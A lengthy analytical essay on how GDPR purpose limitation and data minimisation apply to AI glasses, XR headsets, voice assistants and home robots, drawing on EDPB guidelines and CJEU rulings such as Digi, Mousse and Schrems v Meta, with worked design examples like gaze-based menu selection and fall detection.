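| Recognising the speaker | Opening the calendar only for the wearer's voice | Explicit consent |
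| Profiling for content | Suggesting restaurants based on past questions | The contract if personalisation is an intrinsic part of the service, otherwise normally consent |
| Profiling for advertising | Showing offers based on past questions | Always consent |

The line between carrying out requests and improving the service is the one that companies are most likely to dispute. The EDPB gives the example of a user who has to repeat a command three times. The company passes the recordings to human reviewers, who correct the transcripts, and adds the result to its training data. The user would presumably like the assistant to understand them next time. But the EDPB reasons that people sign up for an existing service, which already works when they take it out of the box, so improving it is not necessary for the contract. (Reuse for training raises further questions of its own.)

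A company that relies on consent has to offer a separate choice for each purpose, so that a user can accept voice recognition and refuse human review. Once the assistant has answered, the company should delete the data unless it has a legal basis for keeping them for a specific purpose. If a reviewer finds a recording that the assistant made because it misheard the wake phrase, the company should delete it immediately and not use it for any purpose.

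This scheme works well for separating what the user wants from what the company wants, but it does much less to limit what "carrying out requests" can cover. The EDPB's 2021 examples of requests include turning off a light, finding a petrol station and asking whether a train is running. Camera glasses with a current AI model can also read out a stranger's letter or give an opinion on a mole, and these tasks still count as carrying out a request.

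### Describing a system by its abilities

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, has considered the related problem of a developer who trains a general-purpose model without knowing what customers will use it for. It accepts in *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can list all of a model's future applications at the training stage. Under the CNIL's *AI system development*, the developer must instead state the type of system, such as a large language model or a computer vision system, and the functions and capabilities that are technically feasible. Slides by the CNIL (2024) and a checklist by the CNIL (2025) also require both.

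In the CNIL's examples, "Development of a generative AI model" is not enough because it does not specify what the model can do. "Development of a model to identify a person's age" includes an ability but no type of system, so a reader cannot tell whether it will analyse faces, voices or purchases. "Development and improvement of an AI system" includes neither. One CNIL example with enough detail lists what the system is meant to detect, including vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture and road signs.

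The provider of an assistant probably could not borrow this approach for the sensing itself by stating that its glasses "interpret text, images and sound". The CNIL made its concession for the development phase, when future uses are unknown. If a developer knows the use, the CNIL expects that use to be the purpose of both development and deployment, and a company selling glasses to consumers knows far more about their use than the developer of the underlying model did. A list of abilities also describes only what a device can do with a camera image, not why it should take one at a particular moment.

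Some lawyers doubt that a technical description is enough to count as a purpose, even for training. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, question whether "machine learning" can be a purpose, because it is a method and because people must be able to foresee what a company will do with their data. They would examine training, validation and application separately, since each may involve a change of purpose.

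### When a company wants to use the data for something else

Companies often think of new uses for data they already hold. A company may use the data in a new way if the person consents to that use, or if a law that meets the GDPR's conditions provides for it. Otherwise it has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), the main issue in *Digi*.

In April 2018, while dealing with a technical fault on one of its servers, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, and then forgot to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker" got into the company's data, which covered about 322,000 people, and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian authority fined the company 100 million forints (about €248,000).

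The Court reasons in three steps. A controller first has to ask whether it is processing the data further. It nearly always is, because anything it does with data after collecting them counts as further processing, even copying them into another database.

It then has to ask whether the purpose has changed, since the test applies only if it has. Digi argued that its purpose had not changed, because the copy kept subscribers' data accessible, just as the original did. The authority replied that the copy was for running tests and correcting errors. The Court told the Hungarian court to judge the copy by those purposes, because they were the reason Digi had created it. So a company cannot avoid the test by describing its old and new uses so generally that they sound alike.

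If the purpose has changed, the controller has to consider at least five factors:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the controller;
3. the nature of the data, in particular whether they are special-category data;
4. the possible consequences for the person;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

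The GDPR assigns no weights to these factors. According to the CJEU, they reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original and new purposes, and ensure that the new use does not depart from what people can legitimately expect. The Court described the aim much as the Working Party had in 2013, as a balance between predictability and some flexibility for the company.

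The Court's reasoning on this test mostly favoured Digi. Errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers were paying for, so the Court saw a specific link between correcting them and performing the contracts, and it thought customers could expect such work. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the tests did any harm, or that safeguards were missing, although the Hungarian court still had to check this. But the Court held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors, even if, like Digi, it does so by mistake.

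A glasses maker could rely on this if it copied a few days of motion readings to find out why head tracking keeps failing, and then deleted them. The EDPB's view that improving a service is not necessary for the contract does not rule this out, because a use can be compatible with a contract without being necessary for it. It is unclear how far the argument extends beyond repairing a fault to improving the product in general. The Court stressed that the errors could harm the service customers had already paid for, whereas the lack of a new feature usually would not.

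### From rendering to advertising

Suppose a headset measures gaze only to render the picture sharply where the wearer looks. A year after launch, the maker starts placing advertisements in virtual scenes and wants to charge advertisers by how long wearers look at each one. The maker already has the gaze data and wants to use it for this without asking for consent.

The link between the two purposes is weak. Rendering improves the wearer's picture, while measuring attention is used to bill advertisers. The headset would work just as well without measuring attention, whereas Digi's subscriber database would have worked less well if its errors had been left uncorrected. The maker could reply that advertising keeps the price down, but that argument would link advertising to practically anything a company sells.

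As for the context, a wearer cannot use the headset with their eyes closed, and people control where they look much less than what they click on. The maker also cannot assume that wearers expect their data to be used for advertising. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Someone who has paid for a headset has even less reason to expect it.

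*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,015 people in the United States and Germany about augmented-reality glasses and phones. It asked how comfortable they would be if an assistant app could determine one of eleven things about them, such as stress, location or sexual preference. The questions varied who would receive the data and how long the app would store it. Before answering, some participants read about a use meant to sound beneficial, some read about a less attractive use, and the rest weren't given one.

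For all eleven, people were more comfortable the more beneficial the use seemed. The location question is the closest to the advertising case. In one version, the app offered hands-free navigation, and in the other it tracked the person indoors to target advertisements at them. People were generally less comfortable if friends, work contacts, company employees or the public could see the data than if it stayed on the device. Keeping data for a month bothered people no more than keeping it for a day, and indefinite storage made a significant difference for only five of the eleven. German participants were more concerned than Americans about most items.

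This supports the idea behind purpose limitation, that people judge the use and not only the data. It is weaker evidence on the legal question, because the survey had no question about reusing gaze data from rendering, most participants had never owned such glasses, and people can be comfortable with a use they don't expect. The German participants were also much younger, about 30 on average against 44 in the United States, which makes the comparison between countries less reliable. To establish what buyers of a particular headset expect, an authority would probably learn more from its packaging, advertisements and setup screens. The EDPB takes a similar approach with voice assistants, considering how a company promotes its service when deciding whether personalisation is an intrinsic part of it.

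The nature of the data also counts against the maker. Eye movements alone can identify people and, in research that Bozkir and colleagues cite, also revealed their gender. To measure attention, the company has to combine them with a record of what was displayed, which makes them even more revealing. Article 9 could apply if the company drew conclusions from who lingered on an advertisement for an antidepressant or a dating app.

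The consequences and safeguards depend on the design. If the company stores data on each person's attention under their account, it can build a profile, show them the same product until they buy it, or sell access to people who seem easy to tempt. The headset could instead add up the viewing time on the device, send only the total, which the company merges with thousands of others, and delete the readings.

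The account-based version would very likely fail the test. It does badly on all five factors, and its link to the original purpose and its fit with people's expectations, which the Court emphasised, are much weaker than in *Digi*. The version with totals has a better case. It may also qualify for the exception for statistics in Article 5(1)(b), since WP203 counted some market research as statistics. Under Recital 162, though, the result must be aggregate data, and the company may not use it for decisions about a particular person.

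Even then, the ePrivacy Directive would apply, because the maker is reading data from the user's device. The EDPB holds that advertising is never a service the user has explicitly requested, so the exemption from consent does not apply. In its guidelines on connected cars, it also said that a company cannot use the compatibility test for data it obtained from a user's device under the directive's rules. A court might disagree, since Article 6(4) of the GDPR does not contain this exception. Until one does, a company that measures attention without consent is taking a considerable risk.

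The maker also has to explain why it still has the data. Rendering needs each reading only for an instant, and a maker that deleted readings promptly would have none to reuse. If it has a year's archive, it must have kept the readings for some other purpose or broken the storage rule that the Court applied to Digi. The maker could instead name attention measurement as a purpose when it first collects the data. The compatibility test would then not apply to the measurement, but the maker would need consent for it from the start.

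### Letting each request set the purpose

A company may reasonably object that all of this suits a product with a few known functions, whereas an open-ended assistant is useful because nobody has decided in advance what it is for. If the provider tries to list every purpose, the list will be incomplete or too long to read, and a shorter list will be vague. Funta and Kohlenz, who write about machine learning in sales, see a structural tension between the GDPR, which requires purposes to be clearly defined in advance, and machine learning, whose results cannot be fully determined beforehand.

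But the GDPR does not require a company to know every purpose when it launches the product. Under *Digi*, the company must identify the purpose by the time it collects the data, which for an assistant can be when the user makes a request. If the wearer says "read me this sign", the glasses take an image for the purpose of reading that sign, and that purpose is fulfilled once the assistant answers.

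The device must also listen for its wake phrase before the request, and this listening is a narrow purpose of its own. According to the EDPB's guidelines, voice assistants send no sound from the device until they detect the phrase. If the wearer asks a follow-up question such as "and what does it cost?", the assistant needs the previous image, so the provider could keep it until the conversation ends.

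The wearer makes the request, but the law requires the controller to specify the purpose. In its statement on smart glasses, the EDPB notes that a provider may be a controller when it analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer a question about the surroundings. The sensible way for the provider to specify a purpose is to announce a category in advance, such as "answering questions about what the camera shows, when you ask", and let each request fill in the details. In its guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB mentions presenting purposes in categories as one way to make them clear. The category is broad, but the words "when you ask" prevent it from justifying a camera that is always on. Those words do little to protect bystanders, who usually will not know that the wearer has asked a question.

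### Memory and unprompted help

The approach fails when the assistant needs data from before the request. "Where did I leave my keys?" is a specific question, but the glasses can only answer it if they were recording when the wearer put the keys down, before making any request. Glasses that take an image every ten seconds for 14 hours store 5,040 images a day. If the wearer asks three questions about the past and each answer requires one image, the other 5,037 served no request. The only purpose that covers them is answering whatever the wearer may later ask.

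A provider could defend such a feature by pointing out that the wearer switched it on to recall things and that the company uses the images for nothing else. That purpose does limit use, since it rules out adding the images to an advertising profile, for example. But it sets hardly any limit on collection, and under WP203 the purpose should show which processing it excludes. No CJEU judgment settles whether a strict limit on use can make up for such broad collection.

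Narrower memory features avoid the problem. "Remember this label" is a request like any other. A feature that notes where the wearer last put down their keys, wallet and glasses case has a purpose anyone can understand, and the device can discard images that show none of the three. Both are less useful than a complete record, and some wearers, such as people with memory loss, may need more.

An assistant that stores its answers can also reuse them later. If the wearer asks on Monday what a pill is for, and on Thursday the assistant uses that exchange to recommend a pharmacy, it has processed the data further. The provider then has to show that the recommendation serves the same purpose as the original answer or a compatible one, and the data involved is health data.

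An assistant that speaks or acts without being asked can still have a specific purpose if someone decided in advance what it should look for. The EDPB mentions real-time hazard awareness as a disability aid, and glasses that warn a blind wearer of a kerb or an approaching bicycle have a specific purpose even though the wearer does not ask about each one. The same applies to a standing instruction such as "tell me if I leave the stove on".

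When the assistant itself decides what to mention, a purpose such as "offer help when it may be useful" is even broader than "help with whatever the user asks", because no request limits it. The assistant may also draw inferences that the wearer never wanted. The EDPB gives sentiment analysis and health assessment as examples of processing far beyond what users of a voice assistant would reasonably expect. The survey by Bozkir and colleagues suggests that an assistant's appeal depends on the details of what it does. In the more attractive of its two scenarios on alertness, the assistant warned people of hazards they might miss while driving or cycling, while in the other it kept telling them that they were tired.

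Robots complicate this further, because they break a task into steps that nobody has spelled out. A robot told to tidy the living room may read the first lines of a letter to decide whether it is rubbish, which serves the task. If the letter is a bill and the robot also stores the due date and reminds the resident a week later, it is using the data for a new purpose, even if the resident welcomes the reminder. The provider could argue that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, or it could have the robot ask first whether the resident wants a reminder. The resident's agreement would supply the missing purpose, but not if the bill belongs to a flatmate.

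## How do authorities and courts decide how much sensing is necessary?

When a wearer says "read me this sign", the request establishes why the glasses take a picture. Data minimisation governs what the request leaves open, including whether the glasses need one image or ten seconds of video, whether the image has to leave the phone, and how long anyone may keep it. Most disputes about data minimisation are about what "necessary" means.

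### Comparing a design with its alternatives

An image of the sign is adequate if the letters are sharp enough to read. Data are relevant if they help read the sign, which rules out the wearer's heart rate. Necessity is harder to judge because it requires comparing the design with alternatives the company could have chosen.

Under the CJEU's usual formula, processing is necessary only if the company could not reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights. A reviewer therefore has to look for an alternative that intrudes less and works about as well. If one exists, the original design fails the test, however useful it is.

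In *TK* (C-708/18, 2019), the Court applied the necessity test to cameras. The owners' association of an apartment block in Bucharest had installed cameras in the shared areas after burglaries and vandalism, and one resident objected. The Court counted it in the association's favour that it had first tried a milder measure, an entry system with an intercom and magnetic cards, which had not stopped the offences. But the association also had to consider running the cameras only at night or outside working hours, and blocking out areas that it did not need to watch. The necessity test therefore applies to each setting of a camera as well as to the decision to install one.

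The law is less clear on how much worse an alternative may perform before a company can reject it. In *Huber* (C-524/06, 2008), about Germany's central register of foreign residents, the Court accepted that a central database could be necessary if it allowed authorities to apply residence law more effectively. By analogy, a glasses maker need not adopt an alternative that misreads every third sign. A company could abuse this by defining its service so that only its own design qualifies, for example by promising answers a tenth of a second faster when users wouldn't notice the difference. A reviewer should therefore measure effectiveness by what the user is trying to do.

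### A train ticket and a form of address

*Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, concerns data that a company found convenient. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that defends the rights of LGBT people, complained to the CNIL that selling a ticket does not require knowing a passenger's gender identity. SCL's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) recounts that the CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse challenged that decision before France's Council of State, which asked the CJEU whether a company could justify collecting these titles because they are customary in business letters.

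SNCF Connect wanted customers' titles so that it could address them in the usual way. The Court accepted that communicating with a customer can be part of a transport contract, since the company has to send the ticket and announce changes. But the company can do this with a neutral greeting. According to the CJEU's press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), collecting the title is "not objectively indispensable", particularly where the purpose is to personalise commercial communication. Data are not necessary just because the contract mentions them or the company finds them useful.

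The company could not easily rely on legitimate interest instead. The Court held that this basis fails if the company did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it went beyond what was strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, for instance because of a risk of discrimination. Customers' right to object later does not count when assessing necessity, because otherwise a company could collect too much from everyone and correct this only for the few who object.

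SNCF Connect had a better argument for asking about gender on some journeys, since night trains may have compartments reserved for women and staff may need to know a passenger's gender to assist someone with a disability. The Court said the company could ask only those passengers. Particle News' *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms* reports that the Council of State later applied the ruling and found the blanket requirement unlawful.

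This part of the judgment matters for devices with many functions. If one wearer in ten uses a fitness coaching feature that needs heart rate, the provider can measure those wearers' heart rates while they exercise, but it cannot use the feature to justify measuring everyone's. Sensors are a harder case than a mandatory field on a web form. Removing the field leaves the train journey unchanged, but removing a camera from a headset may make the product worse, and *Mousse* gives little help in deciding how much worse is acceptable.

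### Limits by time and by type

*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, concerned Meta's practice of keeping and combining nearly everything it collected. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, used Facebook and had not posted anything about his sexual orientation there, but he received advertising aimed at gay men. Meta had tracked his browsing on other companies' sites through plug-ins, small pieces of its code on their pages. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, some of those sites were for gay users.

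Austria's supreme court asked the CJEU whether data minimisation allows a platform to target advertising by aggregating and analysing all the data it holds, without any limit on time or type. The CJEU ruled that it does not, whether the data came from the user or from third parties, and whether the platform collected them on its own site or elsewhere.

The Court started from an earlier case, C-175/20, in which the Latvian tax authority had asked a classified-advertising website for details of people selling cars, month after month. There it had held that a controller may not collect personal data in a "generalised and indiscriminate" way. In *Schrems*, it added two limits:

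- **Time.** A company may keep data only as long as its purpose requires, and processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful as the data age. Storing users' data indefinitely for targeted advertising is a disproportionate interference with their rights.
- **Type.** A company may not use everything it has regardless of how sensitive it is. The Court pointed out that Meta monitored a large part of people's online activity, which could make them feel that someone was watching their private lives continuously.

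Schrems had also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), the CJEU held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation from outside the platform.

The judgment doesn't set a retention period in months or list which data are permitted, so the Austrian court must decide what is proportionate, and other companies must set and defend their own limits. Taylor Wessing's *What does the recent CJEU decision in Schrems v Meta mean*, a law firm's commentary, describes the ruling as particularly relevant to social networks and to businesses that aggregate data for advertising. But the Court based its answer on Article 5(1)(c), which applies to every controller, including a headset maker that does neither, and a headset can record more of a person's day than Facebook's plug-ins did. A headset maker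 could more easily argue that the ruling is less relevant to it when the data serve a purpose that benefits the wearer, such as calibrating the eye tracker, because the Court weighed the interference against advertising in particular.

A provider that stores gaze data, voice data and room scans in one account with one deletion date would struggle to show that it had considered each type of data separately. A voice command and a scan of a child's bedroom serve different purposes and are needed for different lengths of time.

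### Protection by design and by default

Courts usually examine a product after people have bought it, but Article 25 of the GDPR applies earlier. It requires controllers to build in measures that put the data protection principles into practice, both when they decide how the processing will work and while it is running. Lawyers call this data protection by design. When choosing the measures, controllers may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people.

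Article 25(2) requires data protection by default, which means the controller may process only the data necessary for each purpose unless the user changes a setting. This applies to how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. A headset that arrives with "share room scans to improve our products" switched on would probably conflict with this rule, even if the wearer could turn the setting off in a menu.

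The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019*, finalised in October 2020, explain both duties. Under these guidelines, a controller should first ask whether it can avoid using personal data altogether. If it cannot, it should restrict collection and access, and aggregate, pseudonymise or delete data as soon as the purpose allows. A controller that cannot afford a measure must still comply, but it may choose a cheaper one that is also effective. A design that was acceptable at launch may become unacceptable as better techniques become available.

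In an EDPB example close to sensor data, a transport company wants to plan its timetable using the records passengers create when they hold their tickets to a reader. In thinly populated areas, a regular journey could identify the person making it. The timetable does not depend on who travelled, so the company stores each journey separately, without the ticket number that would link them. If a single journey could still identify someone, the company removes the beginning and end of the route. It can still see which trains are crowded without keeping information about where passengers live.

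Article 25 binds controllers, but not manufacturers as such. Recital 78 says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. A company that sells a robot but never decides what happens to the robot's recordings may therefore not be bound by Article 25, even though its hardware determines what later controllers can do.

### Cars, security cameras and smart speakers

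The closest precedents for always-on sensing are three sets of EDPB guidelines on older products. Each translates "necessary" into settings an engineer could implement.

The EDPB's guidelines on connected vehicles, finalised in March 2021, recommend that companies process personal data inside the vehicle wherever possible. Where an insurer charges by driving style, for example, the car or a separate technical provider can turn the raw readings on braking and acceleration into a score, and the insurer receives only the score. The EDPB also recommends that the car start tracking its location only when the driver opens a function that needs it, rather than when the engine starts, and that an icon show when tracking is on. In the EDPB's view, a weather app should not be able to read the car's position every second, even if the driver consents, because the weather varies too little over such short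 distances for those readings to be useful.

An example in the same guidelines counts against memory features that record in case something happens. A complete history of each car's movements would help a company recover stolen cars, but the EDPB would allow it to transmit the location only once the owner has reported a theft. This works because the car can still transmit its position after the theft. Lost keys with no transmitter can't, so a memory feature that starts recording only after they are lost may not help find them.

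The EDPB's guidelines on video devices, finalised in January 2020, focus on where and when cameras run. Before installing cameras, a shop should consider fences, better lighting or stronger locks. If it still needs cameras, they should normally cover only its own premises, and running them at night and outside working hours is usually enough. A shopkeeper generally notices damage within a day or two, so the longer the shop stores footage, especially beyond 72 hours, the more justification it needs. Sometimes a guard watching live video is enough, and the system need not record.

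Those rules assume a camera fixed to a wall. Glasses have no set boundary where filming should stop, because their wearer may go from a kitchen to a bus to a doctor's waiting room within an hour. The provider can still apply part of the rule on area by cropping the image to the menu the wearer is holding up, or by letting a robot's owner exclude the bathroom. It can adapt the rule on hours by limiting what triggers the camera, so that it runs only while there is a question to answer.

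The EDPB does not object to a voice assistant listening continuously for its wake phrase, because the device overwrites the sound and transmits nothing until it detects the phrase. It also asks designers to consider filtering out background voices from the command that follows. Someone who wears AI glasses for 14 hours and gives 20 commands of eight seconds each speaks to the assistant for 160 seconds, or about 0.3% of the time. The provider needs only the audio from that 0.3%, though the device may also record some by mistake.

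Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, draws a similar line between sensing and recording. Its guide, *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), argues that an active sensor is not automatically a recording, and that the law should distinguish capturing, processing and storing. The distinction is sound for judging necessity, although the GDPR covers even a frame that the device holds for an instant. It will reassure bystanders less, because they cannot see whether the device discards the frame. In a survey that Bitkom commissioned, 76% of Germans aged 16 or over did not want others to record them with such glasses. The EDPB warns that people may change their behaviour merely because they could be filmed, and prompt deletion does not prevent that.

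In June 2026, the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology published newer guidance for headsets, a working paper on extended reality with recommendations for policymakers and developers. The German federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) chairs the group, in which data protection authorities work with government agencies, non-governmental organisations and researchers, according to the BfDI's page *Berlin Group*. The group's papers are not binding, but they indicate where regulators from different countries agree. According to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 18 Jun* (2026), the extended reality paper uses examples from gaming and wearables and considers the data of uninvolved people as well as users.

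TechGDPR adds that 20 minutes in a virtual-reality simulation reportedly generate nearly two million recordings of body language. That is roughly the rate at which a headset can produce data by tracking the head and both hands, which is 6.8 million numbers an hour. But this is a count of sensor output, and it does not show whether the company needs to keep any of the data or could display a stable image with less.

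### Reading data from the user's own device

When data leave the glasses or headset, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive also requires consent. This rule protects the user's device. In *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019), a case about cookies, the CJEU held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. A company therefore cannot avoid it by arguing that a gaze log is anonymous.

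The directive exempts what is needed solely to transmit a communication over a network, as well as what is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The Article 29 Working Party explained in 2012 that the exemption for requested services depends on whether, from the user's point of view, the requested function would work without the access. If the wearer asks for a translation of a menu, the provider may fetch the image of the menu without separate consent, but it may not use this exemption to fetch the wearer's location for marketing.

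The EDPB interpreted the rule broadly in guidelines it finalised in October 2024. Information counts as stored even if it stays in the device's working memory only very briefly. The rule also applies if software computes a result locally and then sends it to a server. But if gaze data are used only to sharpen the picture and never leave the headset, the provider has a strong case that it needs no consent, because nobody outside gains access to the data and rendering is part of what the wearer requested.

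The directive's necessity test is stricter than the GDPR's because it has no exception for legitimate interest. Under the GDPR, a company may be able to rely on that exception when it has a good reason of its own, such as finding out why an app crashes. But the directive protects fewer people, because Article 5(3) requires consent from the device's user and not from the people the device records.

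The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would move the rule into the GDPR where personal data are involved and add exceptions, such as for security.

### Seven settings a reviewer can check

These judgments and guidelines suggest that a reviewer can assess a device one function at a time, asking about seven settings for each, without first agreeing on an abstract definition of necessity. Article 35 of the GDPR requires companies to assess necessity in writing before they start high-risk processing, so they should often have the answers already.

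| Setting | Question | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Would a less revealing sensor, or none, do the job? | Locks and lighting before cameras |
| Precision | How much detail does the result depend on? | Train journeys without their start and end |
| Sampling rate | How often does the answer change? | No weather app that reads the location every second |
| Trigger | What event shows that someone needs the data? | Wake phrase; reported car theft |
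| Area | Which part of the scene does the task involve? | Cameras that stop at the property line |
| Recipient | Who needs the raw data, and who only the result? | Insurer that receives only a driving score |
| Retention | When does the data stop being useful for this purpose? | Shop footage beyond 72 hours; *Schrems* |

The reviewer should ask the questions separately for each recipient of the data. The headset's own software may need 120 sensor measurements a second, while an app needs one result a minute. A company that gives a single answer for the whole product will tend to give the highest rate any recipient needs.

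Each question needs a good answer of its own, because a camera that starts only on request can still send its images to a contractor who keeps them for five years. But the settings affect one another. If a task requires continuous sensing, there is more reason to demand a less revealing sensor and quick deletion.

### Selecting from a menu by eye

Suppose a wearer opens menus in a headset by looking at a button and pinching two fingers. The eye tracker measures gaze direction 120 times a second:

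120 × 3,600 = 432,000 samples an hour.

If the wearer makes 200 selections in that hour, the app needs data on only those 200 events, but there are 2,160 gaze samples per selection.

It does not follow that the headset should measure only 200 times. It cannot know in advance when the wearer will pinch, and it has to know where they are looking at that moment. It may also average the last tenth of a second, or 12 samples, because eyes jitter. But if each menu is open for three seconds before a selection, the menus are open for 600 seconds in total, during which the tracker produces 72,000 samples. Selection needs none of the other 360,000. (Rendering may need them, but that is a separate purpose with its own answers.)

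How precise the data is and who receives it make a bigger difference. An app with a menu of eight buttons needs to receive only the wearer's choice, not the angle of either eye or how long the wearer hesitated over another button. The headset can work out which button was chosen, pass on "button 5" and discard the 12 samples. The headset's own software could also highlight the button under the wearer's gaze without reporting it to the app, so the app would not need the full stream for that either.

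The reviewer should also ask whether the function needs gaze at all. The wearer could point with a controller or use a wristband that detects hand gestures, which the EDPB's statement mentions. Both reveal less than an eye tracker, though a wristband also collects data. Pointing works about as well for many people, but it is impossible for a wearer who cannot move their hands, so an authority that banned selection by eye would be applying the test badly. A device that offered both hand and eye control, with gaze off until the wearer chooses it, would be easier to defend.

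A developer who wants to find out which buttons people overlook has a separate purpose. That purpose also requires far less data than 432,000 samples. For example, the total viewing time for each button across many users would be enough.

### A home robot's map

A robot vacuum needs a lasting map because mapping the home again for every run would waste time and battery. The retention limit therefore differs from the one for gaze data. The robot can keep its current map for as long as the owner uses it, but it doesn't need older maps.

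A map of a 60-square-metre home divided into five-centimetre squares has 24,000 cells, each marked as free, blocked or unknown, and takes up 24 kilobytes at one byte per cell. One-centimetre squares would need 600,000 cells and would show the outlines of furniture much more clearly, but would do little to help a robot 35 centimetres wide work out where it can fit. If the grid is so coarse that the robot mistakes the top of a staircase for floor, the data is inadequate, which also breaches the data minimisation principle.

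The company's servers seldom need the map. The owner may want to see it on a phone or send the robot to the kitchen while away from home, but the company can do this by passing on an encrypted copy that it cannot read. The owner can name the rooms, so the robot does not have to recognise them from pictures. Any front camera needs to run only while the robot moves.

Detailed sensing is easier to justify for a robot that puts away dishes. It needs to measure a cup's shape to within millimetres and take colour images to tell glass from plastic. Most of that detail is useful only while the cup is in reach. Afterwards, it is enough to record that the cups are on the second shelf, since the robot can look again next time.

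### Noticing a fall

An assistant that detects when an older person falls may need to sense continuously. People cannot turn sensing on just before they fall, and a person who has lost consciousness cannot say a wake phrase or press an alarm button. The button is less intrusive than continuous sensing, but it is not comparably effective because it fails in the most dangerous cases.

That conclusion covers only the trigger, and the provider also has to choose a sensor. An accelerometer in the glasses records sudden movement and nothing about the room, but many people take their glasses off in bed and in the shower. A radar sensor on the wall covers those times and produces no recognisable picture. A camera probably gives the clearest view, but it also films visitors and people changing clothes. A provider that wants to use cameras would have to show that the alternatives, alone or together,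 miss substantially more falls. Excluding the bathroom is the obvious way to limit the area covered, but people often slip there, which makes a sensor that takes no pictures more important in that room.

An accelerometer that takes 50 readings a second produces 4.32 million readings in a day. To recognise a fall, the device might need the last ten seconds, or 500 readings, which it can keep overwriting. Unless there is an alarm, nothing has to leave the device.

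Suppose a person falls twice a year and their fall-detection system raises one false alarm a week. The provider then receives 54 alarms a year, of which 52, or 96%, are false. If each alarm sends a video clip to a call centre, staff will see 52 scenes from someone's private life and two emergencies. The device could instead ask aloud whether the person is all right and contact the call centre only if there is no answer within, say, 20 seconds. This would delay help slightly in a real emergency, and a doctor might consider even that delay too long. A reviewer would need evidence on how much the delay matters, and for some patients it will rule out the less intrusive design.

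The provider may also want to keep the readings from every alarm to reduce mistakes. That is a separate purpose, and because the readings concern a person's health, the provider will usually need explicit consent for it.

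## Which designs collect less, and what do they cost in function?

A fall detector that stores only the last ten seconds of readings doesn't need to send any data until it raises an alarm. Few other functions can work with so little data, but engineers have several ways to reduce what a sensor stream reveals. Some prevent data from reaching a company, while others alter data the company already holds or restrict access to it.

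Data minimisation limits how much personal data a controller collects, passes on and keeps. Encryption and access controls fall under the GDPR's separate security duty in Article 32, which applies even to data the controller needs. A company can't justify an unnecessary recording by encrypting it. Article 25 names pseudonymisation as a way to put data minimisation into practice, but pseudonymised data stay personal for whoever holds the key.

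The 2026 review of motion privacy by Ibragimov and colleagues covers 50 papers on defences. In 27, the defence alters the live stream before apps or other users receive it, and in 20 it alters stored recordings. In only three does it change what the sensors pick up, for instance with footwear that disguises the wearer's walk or something that obscures the eye cameras. Only this last approach protects wearers from the headset's own manufacturer, but it is uncomfortable or makes tracking worse. A manufacturer can give wearers the same protection by leaving a sensor out, as Meta did with the camera in its audio-only glasses, but the device then loses every function that needs that sensor.

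### Telling the app only what the wearer selected

Apple's Vision Pro headset lets wearers select buttons by eye and sends the app only their selection. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), Apple does not receive eye input or share it with apps or websites, and the eye measurements from setup stay on the device. Apps need permission to receive hand movements, and this data includes the approximate size and shape of the hands. Apps get no information about the room by default. According to a privacy overview that 9to5Mac reproduced, an app that takes over the whole view can ask the wearer for it.

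Other manufacturers leave more to the wearer. When Apple presented the Vision Pro, Tech Policy Press' *where you look is personal* noted that withholding gaze data was not the industry standard, and contrasted it with Meta's Quest Pro, where users control the sharing. Google's Android XR, which runs on Samsung's Galaxy XR headset, has separate permissions for coarse and fine eye tracking, so an app that only animates an avatar's eyes does not need to request precise gaze data.

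Withholding gaze data from apps minimises the data developers collect, but not what the headset itself measures. It also rules out some useful functions. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks for exact or approximate gaze data for apps that stream pictures from another computer. An app that knew roughly where the wearer was looking could send only that area in full detail. Without gaze data, it has to send more detail than the eye can use or accept a blurrier picture. The developer suggests that Apple could vet these apps individually.

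A permission prompt alone does not guarantee that gaze stays private, because an app may also be able to estimate it without permission. Headsets that draw the picture sharply only where the wearer looks give the graphics chip more work there, and this shows up in performance figures that apps can ordinarily read. In *EyeSpy*, Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) used these figures to estimate gaze without access to the eye tracker, with an average error of 1.1 to 4.4 degrees across the Quest Pro, the Varjo XR-4 and a desktop system. At a distance of one metre, that is 2 to 8 centimetres, which is often enough to tell which of several large objects someone is looking at. They also built detectors that recognised the attack very reliably, so a headset manufacturer could check apps for it.

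### Recording only on a trigger

A device that records only when something triggers it collects less from the start. If the right moment can't be predicted, the device can keep overwriting a short buffer, as voice assistants do until they detect the wake phrase. Three seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample take up 96 kilobytes, so a buffer of that size holds only the latest three seconds, however long the microphone runs.

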